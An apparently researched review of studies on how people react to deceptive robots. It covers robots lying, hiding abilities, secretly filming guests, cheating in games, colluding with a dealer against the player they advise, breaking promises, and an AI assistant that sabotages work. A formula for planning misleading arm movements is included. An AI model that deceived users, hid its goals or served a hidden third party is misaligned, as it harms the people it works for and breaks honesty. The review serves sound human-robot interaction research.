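The question "How would you justify what the robot did?" invites people to supply an excuse whether or not they accept it, so their answers do not necessarily show approval. Stine Johansen, a research fellow at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study for a general audience, reports that 58 per cent of respondents thought the lie to Maria was justified. But that figure is the share who gave a listed justification, and some of them may have been offering the best defence they could think of.

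*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), a news release from the journal's publisher, errs in the other direction. According to the release, most participants said the hidden filming could not be justified, and about half said the same of the pretended soreness. The actual figures are 58 of 161 participants for the filming and 38 of 166 for the soreness. The release's claims would be correct only if they excluded participants who neither gave a listed justification nor rejected the idea of one.

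The justifications also differ in whom they would help. The lie to Maria spares Maria herself, but filming to check the cleaning, or to make sure guests did nothing illegal, would help the owner of the house. Only protection from burglars would help Alex much, and the story's mention of robberies all but suggested that excuse. Johansen asks whom people are protecting when they decide that a robot may lie. In Alex's case it was often someone else, which may be one reason so few readers could excuse the camera.

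Participants had to think up these justifications themselves, and Rosero and colleagues warn that people may not believe the same words from a robot that has just deceived someone. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* examines more generally how people respond when a robot defends its choice between two conflicting norms. In three experiments with 3,596 people, justifications reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness better than mere explanations did. They worked even on people who disagreed with what the robot had done. This is encouraging for Maria's robot, which can appeal to a respectable norm, but less so for Alex's robot, which has no obvious norm to cite.

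### Most readers suspected the owner

When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 111 of Alex's 161 readers named the property's owner or manager. Sixteen named the robot's programmer or creator, and two named other people, such as renters or intruders. The other 32 (19.9 per cent) named nobody else. In total, 129 readers (80 per cent) named someone else, although the paper's discussion section gives the figure as 85 per cent.

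The pattern was the opposite for the other stories, where 132 of Maria's readers and 123 of Anita's named nobody else as deceptive. Most of those who did name someone else chose the programmer, though 17 of Anita's readers named her or her co-workers.

Readers of Alex's story inferred that the owner knew about the camera, though they weren't told so. They could have been wrong, since the manufacturer might have been collecting the video without telling the owner. But an owner has an obvious reason to watch guests, and there is no mention of a manufacturer in the story. If the robot had belonged to Alex, readers would presumably have suspected the company that made it. The grandmother's breakfast robot is such a case, and none of the three stories resembles it.

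Rosero and colleagues conclude that people sometimes see a robot as a "vessel" through which someone else deceives, a term they take from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. This is close to Sætra's picture of the robot as a costume. Readers who named the owner may still have thought the robot had done wrong, because the question was about anyone *else*. Nobody rated how much blame the robot deserved.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, give some reason to think that blame shifts from one party to the other. In the last of their three studies, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether the agents were humans or machines. If the same happened in the rental house case, suspicion of the owner would have made readers more lenient towards the robot. But Meier and colleagues also found that people blamed machines as much as humans for breaking norms, so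 readers would still have blamed the robot to some extent.

People can hold a robot responsible when it wrongs them in person. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie lied to students about how many items they had found in a scavenger hunt, which kept them from winning $20. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65 per cent of the 40 students said Robovie was at least somewhat morally accountable. They had just lost money to a robot standing in front of them, whereas the people who read about Alex knew the robot only from a few lines of text.

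More worryingly, robots may help the people behind them avoid blame. Rosero and colleagues cite the psychologists Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, who argue that people in power often do harm through an intermediary because this draws attention away from themselves. In one experiment they describe, students preparing for an exam received harsh feedback from an on-screen character. The students blamed the character less if they thought it was a pre-programmed AI than if they thought a person in another room was controlling it.

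The robot stories show signs of this too. Among the readers who brought up programming, 62 per cent in Anita's story and 43 per cent in Maria's did not accuse anyone besides the robot of deception. Readers did accuse the owner of the rental house. A secret recording is useful only to someone who wants to watch it, so they may have wondered who that was.

### The robot, the camera or the rental

Each type of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories also differ in setting, stakes and who gains. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing each type in several settings. This is a serious problem for ranking the types. For example, a robot that lied to Maria about her health to sell her a treatment would be committing external state deception, and one that quietly filmed her in case she fell would be committing hidden state deception. Many people would surely prefer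 the second robot, which would reverse the order in the table. The score of -74.6 applies to secretly filming a guest in a rented house, and another hidden ability might score quite differently.

Secret filming in rented houses makes people angry even when there is no robot. TidBITS's *Find hidden cameras while traveling* (2024) reports that Airbnb now bans all indoor cameras and has always prohibited concealed ones. Readers who knew this would have seen that Alex's host, if responsible, was breaking the rules, and they might have been just as angry about a camera hidden in a smoke alarm.

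A pilot study by the same team is consistent with this. Some participants read early drafts of the stories with a robot, and others read them with a human in its place. In the filming story, 39 of 56 people called the robot deceptive and 33 of 56 called the human deceptive, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Responses did differ in the other two stories, but in opposite directions. More people called the lie to Maria deceptive when a robot told it (40 of 56) than when a human did (23 of 55), while fewer called the complaints about soreness deceptive when they came from a robot (17 of 55) than from a human (35 of 55).

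The pilot groups were small, and the participants said only whether the behaviour was deceptive, not how much they approved of it. Still, if a human housekeeper with a secret camera seems about as deceptive as a robot with one, the objection may have little to do with robots. Rosero and colleagues suggest that readers disapproved because the robot combined machine-like surveillance with a humanlike role. To test that, they would need another group to read about an ordinary hidden camera in the same house.

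It is also unclear what some participants were judging. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, 97 of the 161 participants who read about Alex (60 per cent) clearly named the recording. The other 64 may have answered vaguely or been thinking about something else, such as the cleaning. If they were thinking about the cleaning, the average rating could understate how much people disliked the recording. The data are online, so anyone could recalculate the ratings for the 97 alone.

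Readers of a story have little to lose and no history with the robot. Rosero says in the publisher's release that vignette studies provide baseline findings that later experiments can confirm or dispute, and that live or simulated encounters would probably reveal more. The paper also recommends following people over time while a robot deceives them more than once.

Nobody seems to have done this with the three stories yet, or to have repeated the original study. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Nagy and colleagues measured trust in robots that participants dealt with themselves, but neither involved a hidden camera.

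### Where the prediction about stopping comes from

In their introduction, Rosero and colleagues cite Danaher, among others, for the claim that discovering a robot's concealed abilities may do the relationship irreparable harm. In the discussion, they suggest that readers may have experienced the hidden filming as a betrayal, and add that people who realise a robot has hidden abilities and goals "may consider discontinuing its use" because it mainly serves a third party.

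This is a sensible, cautiously worded guess, but the study has no questions about betrayal, trust or giving up a robot. The robot also did nothing to the participants themselves, and Alex, who might have felt betrayed, never finds out.

Alex also could not stop using the robot, because it belongs to the house and Alex could not cancel the booking. A guest who did find the camera could report the host, and according to TidBITS, Airbnb gives a refund and pays for hotel nights in such cases. But only the owner could get rid of the robot, and most readers suspected the owner of being in on the deception. Rosero and colleagues make a related point when they observe that the people who deploy a robot may see nothing wrong with what it does.

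Their prediction fits a deceived owner much better. They compare their results with press reports about test-model Roomba vacuum cleaners whose pictures of people at home ended up online, but their participants never considered a deceived owner.

Later descriptions of the study have gone further than the paper. George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025), a news article about Rosero's doctoral research, says participants "became less trusting" once they learned the robot could deceive. That may be true, but the researchers did not measure trust before or after. The article also says the robot in the store hid that it could do the job without help, which makes Anita's story sound like another case of a concealed ability.

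Interviews about home robots suggest that people who disapprove of a robot may still keep it. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), participants saw the specification of an imaginary social robot with six features that might invade their privacy. Some were uncomfortable with the data collection but thought it inevitable, an attitude known as privacy resignation. Others were more alarmed. One imagined the robot going through her purse to look at her credit cards, and another wondered how much privacy a person gives up by "just being in the environment with that robot", which is Alex's situation. None had lived with the robot, so they too could only say how they felt in advance. But a user who already believes that every such robot collects data might see little point in returning one, because its replacement would probably do the same.

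## Robots that hide their speed or cheat in games

The people who judged Alex's, Maria's and Anita's robots had only read about them. In other studies, robots deceived people directly, usually in games, where a robot can play a trick and reveal it within minutes. In the experiment most similar to hiding a skill, the robot pretended to be slow.

### The robot that pretended to be slow

Terada and Ito (2011), in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot?*, had people play a robot at *Darumasan ga Koronda*, a Japanese children's game much like Red Light, Green Light. One player faces away and chants the name of the game while the others creep forward, then turns round and catches anyone still moving. The chanter can catch a lot of people by starting slowly and then rushing.

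The robot tried to make the player believe it was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly, then suddenly moved faster than the player expected. Pool hustlers similarly play badly until they are playing for money.

Esposito and colleagues asked twenty people to rate how far they agreed that the robot had outwitted them, that it moved regularly and that its motion was predictable. After the unexpected speed, people felt more outwitted and found the robot less predictable. The lower predictability mainly shows that they noticed the change. The feeling of being outwitted is more interesting, because they could have decided instead that a faulty robot had started working properly.

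Terada and Ito (2011), in *HAI for Deceiving People*, a theoretical paper on human-agent interaction (HAI), argue that a person who feels deceived by a robot must be treating it as something with intentions. People usually predict a machine's behavior from its purpose and the rules it follows, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance. They predict other people's behavior from what those people want and believe, which he calls the intentional stance. When something surprises them, they realize that their current explanation has failed. If someone pays for goods that never arrive, for example, the delivery system may have broken down or the seller may be a fraud, but only fraud involves an intention to deceive.

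Terada and Ito therefore wanted people to feel deceived, as a sign that a robot could seem to have a mind. They were not studying harm, and none of the three statements is about trust or playing again. Feeling outwitted also differs from feeling betrayed. A chess player who walks into a trap has been outwitted but not betrayed, because the opponent owed them no loyalty.

### Cheating or malfunction

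People do not always see an intention behind a robot's misbehaviour. In 2010, Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues at Yale had a humanoid robot called Nico play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with each participant. Hart describes three versions of the game in his lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In one, the robot played fairly. In another, it claimed to have won three rounds that it had lost or tied. In the third, it made three such claims and also changed its hand to the winning shape each time.

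Players took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed hand for cheating. Esposito and colleagues, who put the number of participants at 73, report that the two groups even used different grammar. Players who saw the hand change used more active verbs, as if the robot had done something on purpose. (Somebody had. One of the researchers was secretly operating the robot.)

Hart says that players in the fair game were bored and that those who saw the hand change were more engaged. Esposito and colleagues say that both kinds of cheating were more engaging than fair play, but that players judged the robot's character more harshly when it had clearly cheated.

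Engagement can mean several things, though, including arguing with the robot. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) gives a better idea of what cheated players were doing. In the study, 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot did one of four things: it changed its hand to win, swore, insulted the player or stretched its hand. Twenty people saw each version.

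When the robot cheated in two of the 30 rounds, players said an average of 35 per cent of all their words during those two rounds. The average was 15 per cent when it insulted them, 10 per cent when it swore and 6.5 per cent when it stretched. Two rounds make up 6.7 per cent of the game, so the stretching had no visible effect on how much people talked. More people looked amused by the swearing and the insults than by the cheating, which more often made them look angry, confused or surprised. They also rated the cheating robot as less fair than the other three, so some of the extra engagement was probably protest.

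People's reactions also seem to depend on who benefits from the cheating. Yasuda and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot changed its hand to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent, something that acts on purpose, when it cheated to win. Litoiu and colleagues suggested that humans have a built-in detector for cheats, which would have protected their ancestors from exploitation. Alternatively, people may look for someone to blame when something bad happens to them.

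### Less trustworthy but no less intelligent

In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) compared a cheating robot with a cheating human. They showed people videos of Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships on a grid and the other calls out shots. Each viewer judged either a robot or a human, after seeing that player in one honest game and one dishonest game. In the dishonest game, the player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the hit a miss. The study had 179 participants after exclusions.

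On a seven-point scale, the robot's trustworthiness fell from 5.63 when it was honest to 2.36 when it cheated. The human's fell from 5.38 to 1.88, and the two drops did not differ significantly. The effect of cheating was large. Its partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that cheating accounts for once other measured differences are set aside, was 0.71, and researchers commonly call anything above 0.14 large. But the trustworthiness score was an average of ratings for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness. People who have just watched a player cheat will rate that player as unfair and dishonest, so part of the drop reflects only that they saw the cheating in the video.

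The robot's rating for intelligence rose from 4.95 to 5.22 when it cheated, while the human's fell from 4.68 to 4.48. This difference was statistically significant but modest, with a partial eta squared of 0.04. Averaged over both kinds of player, cheating made no difference to perceived intelligence. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with a typical member of its kind, so the same trick seemed rather clever for a robot but stupid for a human.

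These viewers also watched someone else being deceived. The player on the other side of the board lost the game, and a divider between the two grids hid the ships from him.

### An arm that reaches for the wrong bottle

In *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied a robot arm that conceals which of two bottles it is going to pick up. They first worked out how to make a movement misleading. Their model assumes that a person watching the arm expects it to move efficiently, and so judges each bottle by how well the movement so far would suit it:

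P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

Here G is a possible target, P(G) is how likely the observer thought that target was beforehand, and C is the effort the arm has already used. V(Q→G) is the least effort needed to reach the target from the arm's present position, V(S→G) is the least effort needed from its starting position, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

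Suppose either bottle would take 10 units of effort to reach directly. The arm has spent 5 and could reach the left bottle with 5 more, so it has wasted nothing if the left bottle is its target. Reaching the right bottle would take 8 more, for a total of 13, and the formula multiplies the likelihood of that target by about 0.05 because of the 3 wasted units. An observer who had no preference at first would now be about 95 per cent sure that the arm was going left. To deceive the observer, the robot chooses the path that keeps the probability of its real target as low as possible throughout the movement. In practice, it makes an exaggerated move towards the wrong bottle and swerves at the end.

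Twelve people then played against the arm, trying to guess which bottle it would take and grab that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Participants rated it before and after the deception.

Converted to standard effect sizes, their trust in the robot fell by an average of about 1.0 standard deviation of the individual changes, and their rating of it as an adversary rose by about 1.3. They also rated the robot as more engaging (about 0.7), but this increase was no longer significant after Dragan and colleagues corrected for testing several ratings. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points on the seven-point scale, which was not significant even before the correction. Dragan and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that deception significantly increases engagement and intelligence ratings, which overstates the evidence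 from 12 people.

Only seven of the 12 players thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three made excuses for the arm, such as "it had to stretch its arm out". Ratings seemed to change more among those who thought the deception was intentional, though the groups were tiny. One of the seven trusted the robot as much as before because it had not broken any rules. Other players agreed that it had kept to the rules but trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

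This last reaction is the most relevant to a home robot. The players learned what the robot was capable of, and they could remember that after the game.

### When the robot does it again

Dragan and colleagues tested whether a trick that works once can work six times. They replaced the arm with an animated dot and recruited people online, keeping the answers of 51. In each round, participants watched the dot set off towards one of two targets, guessed which it would reach, and then saw the rest of the movement, so they learned the true target every time.

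One group saw a dot that always exaggerated its movement towards the wrong target. Everyone in this group was wrong in the first round, but by the sixth the trick fooled far fewer of them. A dot that always misleads is easy to beat, because the answer must be the other target. A second group saw a dot that stayed between the targets for as long as possible, which fooled people about half the time overall.

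For the third group, the researchers used game theory. If the player gains a point for each right guess and the robot gains one for each wrong guess, the robot's best policy is to mislead at random half the time. The dot misled players in the first round, when nobody expected it, and mixed misleading and honest movements afterwards. Across the six rounds, this produced more wrong guesses than either other strategy. Even in the last round, players tended to go where the dot seemed to be heading.

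Occasional honesty was apparently enough to keep people believing the dot after they had caught it lying. A home robot that is honest nearly all the time might therefore still be believed after its users catch it in a lie. But players had to guess one target or the other, so they lost little by following the dot. Esposito and colleagues say the ambiguous movement has the greatest potential to keep users' "trust" in the long run, but the study measured only whether people guessed wrong and how confident they were in their guesses, not whether they trusted the dot.

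*Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019) did measure trust, after a longer game in which 30 people played 20 rounds against a simulated robot that adapted its deceptive strategy. Players then rated how their impressions had changed, using a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 6.1 for entertainment, 6.8 for intelligence and 2.2 for trust. The paper compared these with 3.5 instead of the scale's midpoint of 4, but all three are far enough from 4 that this matters little. A bigger weakness is that nobody gave the same ratings for an honest robot, so some of the entertainment may have come from playing any game.

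### Enjoying a robot and trusting it less

The Turkish ice cream robot provides the best evidence that the same deception can lower trust and increase enjoyment, because the same people also rated a direct handover. The robot held the cone on a 55-centimetre rod. It bounced the cone from side to side, twisted it away from the hand, swung it in a large arc, circled to keep it away from the hand and finally waved it about out of reach. Kim and colleagues found these differences from the direct handover:

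| Rating | After the tricks | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptiveness | Higher | 0.52 |
| Challenge | Higher | 0.56 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
| Transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

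The effects in both directions were so large that many of the people who enjoyed the robot more must also have trusted it less. Some participants saw a routine half as long, and others saw one twice as long, but the three groups did not differ significantly on any of these ratings, so the presence of the tricks mattered rather than the length of the routine.

The two reactions may have the same cause. Someone who has been tricked has good reason to expect another trick, so they rate the robot as less reliable and less open. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, that uncertainty also makes the next round worth playing, because a perfectly predictable opponent would be easy to trust but dull.

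A fall in trust is therefore not enough to predict that people will stop using a robot, because that also depends on what they wanted it for. If they wanted entertainment, an unreliable robot may entertain them more than a reliable one. Players in the study by Vazquez and colleagues were on average no less willing to play again after they learned that their referee had lied.

Interest does not prove that people would keep using a robot. The ice cream study's engagement rating covered a single laboratory activity, and Kim and colleagues warn that with repetition, the novelty could wear off or trust could suffer further damage. None of these participants had to decide whether to keep the robot.

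Deception can also make a robot less appealing. False blame, for example, is surprising but unpleasant for the person blamed. Esposito and colleagues describe an experiment by Luc Wijnen and colleagues in which a robot denied its own mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 participants then gave it fewer tokens in an economic game that measures trust. They also found it less friendly, kind and responsible, and no more intelligent.

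### Why a kitchen is different

Kim and colleagues explain their results partly by benign violation theory, which holds that people can find a broken norm funny if the situation seems safe. Participants in these games risked little more than losing a round or missing a pretend ice cream. The stakes are higher in other experiments, where a robot breaks a promise during a game or an adviser seems to side with the dealer. The grandmother's private conversations matter far more to her than a round of rock-paper-scissors, and she cannot regain their privacy once it is lost.

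Games also allow players to mislead one another. Hiding your speed in *Darumasan ga Koronda*, or feinting towards the wrong bottle, is good play. It was against the rules when Nico changed its hand and when the battleship was moved, and people judged both harshly. But they still knew the robot was an opponent, whereas the grandmother thought her robot was on her side.

The tricks also didn't benefit anyone outside the game. The arm hid which bottle it was reaching for, but its opponent knew it was trying to win, whereas the breakfast robot's user didn't know it was working for an advertiser. Someone who discovers a feint can watch the arm more carefully next time. A user who discovers hidden recording has to reconsider everything she said during the past year, and she can't tell by watching the robot whether it is still listening.

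Even a hidden skill that involves no data could be unwelcome at home. If the grandmother's slow robot suddenly crossed the kitchen at full speed, she might be too frightened to be impressed. People felt less safe with the ice cream robot even though its rod was attached by magnets and would come off if it hit them. Those who got the cone did not feel significantly safer than those who didn't.

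## The adviser robot that seemed to side with the dealer

In most of these games, the robot was openly the player's opponent. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) instead gave players a robot that appeared to be on their side. It advised them well for nine rounds, advised them badly when the stakes were highest, and then celebrated with their opponent. Few live experiments come closer to having people discover a robot's hidden objective.

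### Nine good tips and a bad one

The game was a computerised version of Find the Lady. Three cards moved around face down on a tablet, and the player had to say which was the ace. Two robots that looked like desk lamps sat at the table, and neither could speak. The dealer leaned over the tablet and swung from side to side while the cards moved. The adviser watched, used a small plastic arm to press one of three buttons to show where the ace was, and turned to face the player. A researcher secretly operated both robots from outside the room.

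Players started with two chocolate coins, bet one in each round and expected to keep whatever they won. When a player won, the adviser bobbed up and down and the dealer sank, and the two swapped movements when a player ignored the adviser and lost. Players could ignore the tips, but only one person in each group tested them. By the tenth round, someone who had followed every tip had 11 coins, and the last bet was double or nothing.

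Heimann Saadon and colleagues divided 48 people, with an average age of 23, into two groups of 24 with similar attitudes to robots. The tenth tip was as good as the rest for one group but wrong for the other, which the researchers called the collusion group. Players in the collusion group lost everything, and the two robots turned towards each other and bobbed up and down together.

By itself, the wrong tip would be external state deception, because it misled players about a card. The celebration suggested that the adviser had also hidden whose side it was on. It also brought in a third party, which is typical of betrayals. The researchers scripted both events to find out whether players would see a plot or a mistake.

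### "It was their plan all along"

The researchers asked players to describe the experience and say what they thought of the robots. They did not ask about collusion, to avoid suggesting it. In the collusion group, 18 of the 24 players brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen of them said the adviser had worked with the dealer to deceive them, and the other two thought it had made a mistake. Nobody in the other group mentioned intentions, but nothing had happened to them that needed explaining.

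Some players took it personally. One said the adviser "kind of back-stabbed me" and that this had been the robots' plan all along. Another swore at it and said she had trusted it and listened to it. Heimann Saadon and colleagues quote a third as saying "I was betrayed", but later quote her as saying "I was kind of betrayed".

This is better evidence that people felt betrayed than a rating of a written story, because the players were describing something that had just happened to them and chose the word themselves. But Heimann Saadon and colleagues do not say how many players spoke of betrayal. Sixteen players saw deliberate deception, and some of them may have felt outwitted or annoyed rather than betrayed.

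Ten rounds of cards hardly amount to a thick relation in Margalit's sense. The reaction fits better with Sætra's account, in which a robot could betray someone it had just met. Still, some players had begun to see the adviser as a partner. In the group that always got good tips, 13 people talked about whose side it was on. Ten thought it was trying to help, including one who described it as part of her team. The other three felt it was playing against them, even though it had been right every time, and one of them found it condescending.

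Of the 18 people in the collusion group who discussed whose side the adviser was on, 14 thought it sided with the dealer and four still thought it sided with them.

### What the questionnaires add

Players also filled in three questionnaires straight after the game. In the first, they dragged three circles on a screen to show how close they felt the two robots were to each other and to the player. The second asked about the adviser's warmth and competence. The third was the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which covers robots in general and has three parts. All six differences below were in the direction the researchers expected.

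| Measure | t(46) | Reported p | Two-sided p | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots closer to each other | 1.9 | .05 | .06 | 0.55 |
| Adviser less warm | 1.8 | .05 | .08 | 0.52 |
| Adviser less competent | 2.23 | .02 | .03 | 0.64 |
| More negative about interacting with robots | 3.7 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.07 |
| More negative about robots' social influence | 3.6 | < .001 | < .001 | 1.04 |
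| More negative about emotions in dealing with robots | 2.1 | .03 | .04 | 0.61 |

The t value compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. The p value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups were really the same. The last two columns are calculated from the t values and the group sizes.

The first two results are weaker than reported. Values of 1.9 and 1.8 give p values of about .06 and .08 in an ordinary two-sided test, both above the usual cut-off of .05. One-sided tests would give about .03 and .04, so the reported .05 doesn't match those either. The evidence that players saw the robots as partners therefore comes mainly from the interviews. The first two NARS results are much stronger. They are the only two of the six that would stay significant under a strict correction for running six tests, which would require p to be below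 about .008.

Oddly, the groups differed more clearly over robots in general than over the robot that gave the bad tip. But with only 24 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise, and this pattern could be due to chance.

The drop in the adviser's rated competence is also surprising because people have sometimes rated cheating robots as cleverer than honest ones. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that the players were too upset to give the robot credit for anything. A simpler explanation is that an adviser's job is to give good advice, and this one failed when it mattered most. The ice cream robot in Kim and colleagues' experiment was rated slightly more competent, but pulling the cone away was part of its act.

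### Was it the plot or the loss?

The collusion group received a bad tip, lost all its winnings and watched the robots celebrate. The other group experienced none of these, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. People who have just lost everything on a single bet may rate robots lower simply because they are in a bad mood. The stakes were small, and everyone received ten chocolate coins in the end, but when the players answered the questions, they presumably thought they had lost.

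A third group could have separated the explanations by getting the same bad tip and suffering the same loss, but with an adviser that sank afterwards, as it did when a player ignored its advice and lost. If these players became just as negative about robots, the loss or the error would be enough to explain the result. If they were more forgiving, the apparent plot would be the likely cause.

The winners also complicate the comparison, because they had just beaten the dealer ten times with a robot's help, and one said he might now trust robots a little more. Because the researchers measured attitudes with different questionnaires before and after the experiment, they cannot tell how much of the gap came from losers becoming more negative about robots and how much from winners becoming more positive.

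Erel's laboratory later ran an experiment that came close to supplying the missing group. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students take turns with a robotic dog to search for cubes that would help them crack a code. For half the students, the dog was good at finding useful cubes, and for the rest it found only one. Half of each group had an attentive dog, which followed them, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they did not. The other half had a dog that kept its distance and ignored their results.

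The students then solved nine visual puzzles. The dog stood beside the answer it recommended, and its advice was wrong on five. Students whose dog had searched badly but attentively followed its wrong advice about as often as those whose dog had searched well. Students whose dog had searched badly and inattentively followed it less. Ratings of trust in the dog's abilities showed the same pattern. In interviews, 68 per cent of students with the attentive but bad searcher expressed high trust in it, compared with 30 per cent of those with the inattentive one. One student said that the dog was "trying its best".

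A robot can make many mistakes and keep people's trust if it seems to share their disappointment. The adviser seemed to enjoy the player's loss, which may well have done more damage than the bad tip. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers had warned the students that the dog was still in training, and its errors did not cost anyone their winnings. Manor and colleagues measured attitudes to robots in general only before the search, so their results cannot show whether an honest failure changes how people see other robots.

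People might have judged the adviser even less harshly if it had admitted its mistake. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), trust improved when robots acknowledged their errors, and participants remained willing to work with robots in future.

Students followed the dog's bad advice partly because the dog was attentive, which had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. A robot secretly working for somebody else could be just as attentive.

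### From one robot to all of them

Twenty players in the collusion group talked about robots in general, and 15 of them were negative. In the other group, only one of 22 was. One player in the collusion group said the game would make her trust robots less, and another said that next time she would remember she "might get played". Other worries had less to do with the game, such as a fear that robots were arriving in society too soon. Five people remained positive, including one who expected to trust robots more in the army and in natural disasters.

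The NARS measures unease more than distrust. *The persuasive power of robot touch*, an experiment that used the same scale, lists sample items that include feeling "very nervous just standing in front of a robot" and expecting robots to dominate society. A person could agree with both and still think robots are honest. What players said about their next encounter with a robot is therefore the clearest evidence that distrust spread.

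How far distrust spreads affects what a deceived user is likely to do. The grandmother can return her breakfast robot and buy one from another company if it is the only robot she distrusts. But if she distrusts all robots, she may refuse the replacement and also object to a robot in hospital. Makers who have never deceived anyone would then lose a customer, and counting returned machines would miss most of the damage.

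Larger experiments with written stories suggest that people do generalise in this way. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, told 684 people about an office assistant named Ezal, who was either a human or an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. In the other, Ezal downloaded ordinary software and kept working.

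Participants then rated how likely humans and AIs in general were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average for AIs was 3.61 after the story of the AI saboteur and 2.51 after the story of the well-behaved AI. When Ezal was human, the average for humans hardly differed between the two stories (4.15 and 4.05). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, although participants expected more wrongdoing from humans than from AIs even after reading about the AI saboteur.

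The double standard may depend on how people group those involved. In an earlier experiment with an unnamed assistant, sabotage by a human damaged the reputation of human personal assistants about as much as sabotage by a chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots. People may think of "robots" as a narrow group, like a profession, but see humans as too varied to judge by one example.

In these stories, as in the card game, the bad behaviour also caused harm and the neutral behaviour did not. Harm without deceit can be enough to make people expect other systems to fail. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on mistakes by government AI systems. In one, participants read that either an algorithm or a person at a federal agency had mishandled most of the consumer complaints they dealt with. They then considered a state agency that used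 a different algorithm or person. Those who had read about the algorithm were more likely to expect the same failure (5.32 against 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

They were also 0.80 points less willing to take a complaint to the second agency. This is close to avoiding a whole category, although they only stated an intention. Expecting another failure accounted for only 0.19 of those points, so much of the reluctance may have been an ordinary preference for dealing with people.

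In another of their studies, people expected an algorithm's failure to recur in a different algorithm more than they expected a brand's failure to recur at a different brand. By the same logic, users who blame the robot may avoid robots altogether, while those who blame the company may switch to a competitor. Longoni and colleagues also found that the extra generalisation disappeared when they told people that AI systems differ from one another or that a human was overseeing the decisions. An honest maker may therefore be able to limit the damage from another company's scandal.

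### An eleventh round

The card players had no chance to act on their suspicions. The bad tip came in the last round, so there was no later tip to ignore, and the researchers did not offer anyone the choice of playing on with or without the adviser. Heimann Saadon and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may have been temporary, since the players were still worked up when they answered, and that people in interviews may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

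NARS scores are a poor substitute for that choice. Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026), in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, showed 163 people videos of five robots and asked how open they were to having each as a household pet. The part of the scale about social influence accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers, and the part about emotions for about 5 per cent. The part about interacting with robots, which had produced the largest difference in the card game, did not predict openness.

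Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, measured behaviour a little closer to leaving. They showed 72 people photographs of robots and humans for 12 seconds each and let them press a button to remove any photograph early. People who began with more negative attitudes to robots were not significantly more likely to press it. Removing a photograph is a far smaller decision than giving up a robot, and the participants were reacting to appearance rather than deceit. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a bad NARS score as a prediction that someone will stop using a robot.

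A better test would have been another round of cards in which players could switch the adviser off or replace it with a robot they had never met. Players who replaced it would have been rejecting that particular robot, while those who switched it off and played alone might have been rejecting robots altogether.

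## Broken promises, lies and apologies

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I Don’t Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a robot broke a promise early in a game and then either apologised or denied having done so. Unlike the card players, participants played seven more rounds afterwards, with three chances to retaliate. Researchers use the term trust repair for anything a robot or its maker does to win back trust, including apologies and denials like these.

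### A promise that lasted about a minute

Eighty-two people aged 18 to 32, from Yale University and the surrounding town, each sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and played ten one-minute rounds of a game against it. Each player had a tablet and controlled a spaceship, scoring ten points for every asteroid they shot. Sometimes a player received a power-up, which they could use either to blow up every asteroid on the screen, for 20 points each, or to freeze the opponent's ship for 15 seconds.

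Before the third round, Echo said it was in both players' interests not to freeze each other, and promised not to do it. During the round, it received a power-up and froze the player.

Echo's response to breaking its promise varied in two ways. Straight after freezing the player, it either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or cheered. The exclamation made the broken promise look like a competence violation, a breach of trust that people put down to error or lack of ability. The cheer made it look like an integrity violation, which people put down to intention or dishonesty. At the end of the round, Echo either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied having pressed the button. This 2×2 design produced four groups of 20 or 21 people and let the researchers test whether an apology works differently after an error than after a deliberate breach.

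Players received power-ups of their own in rounds 4, 6 and 9. After the game, they rated their trust in Echo on eight statements.

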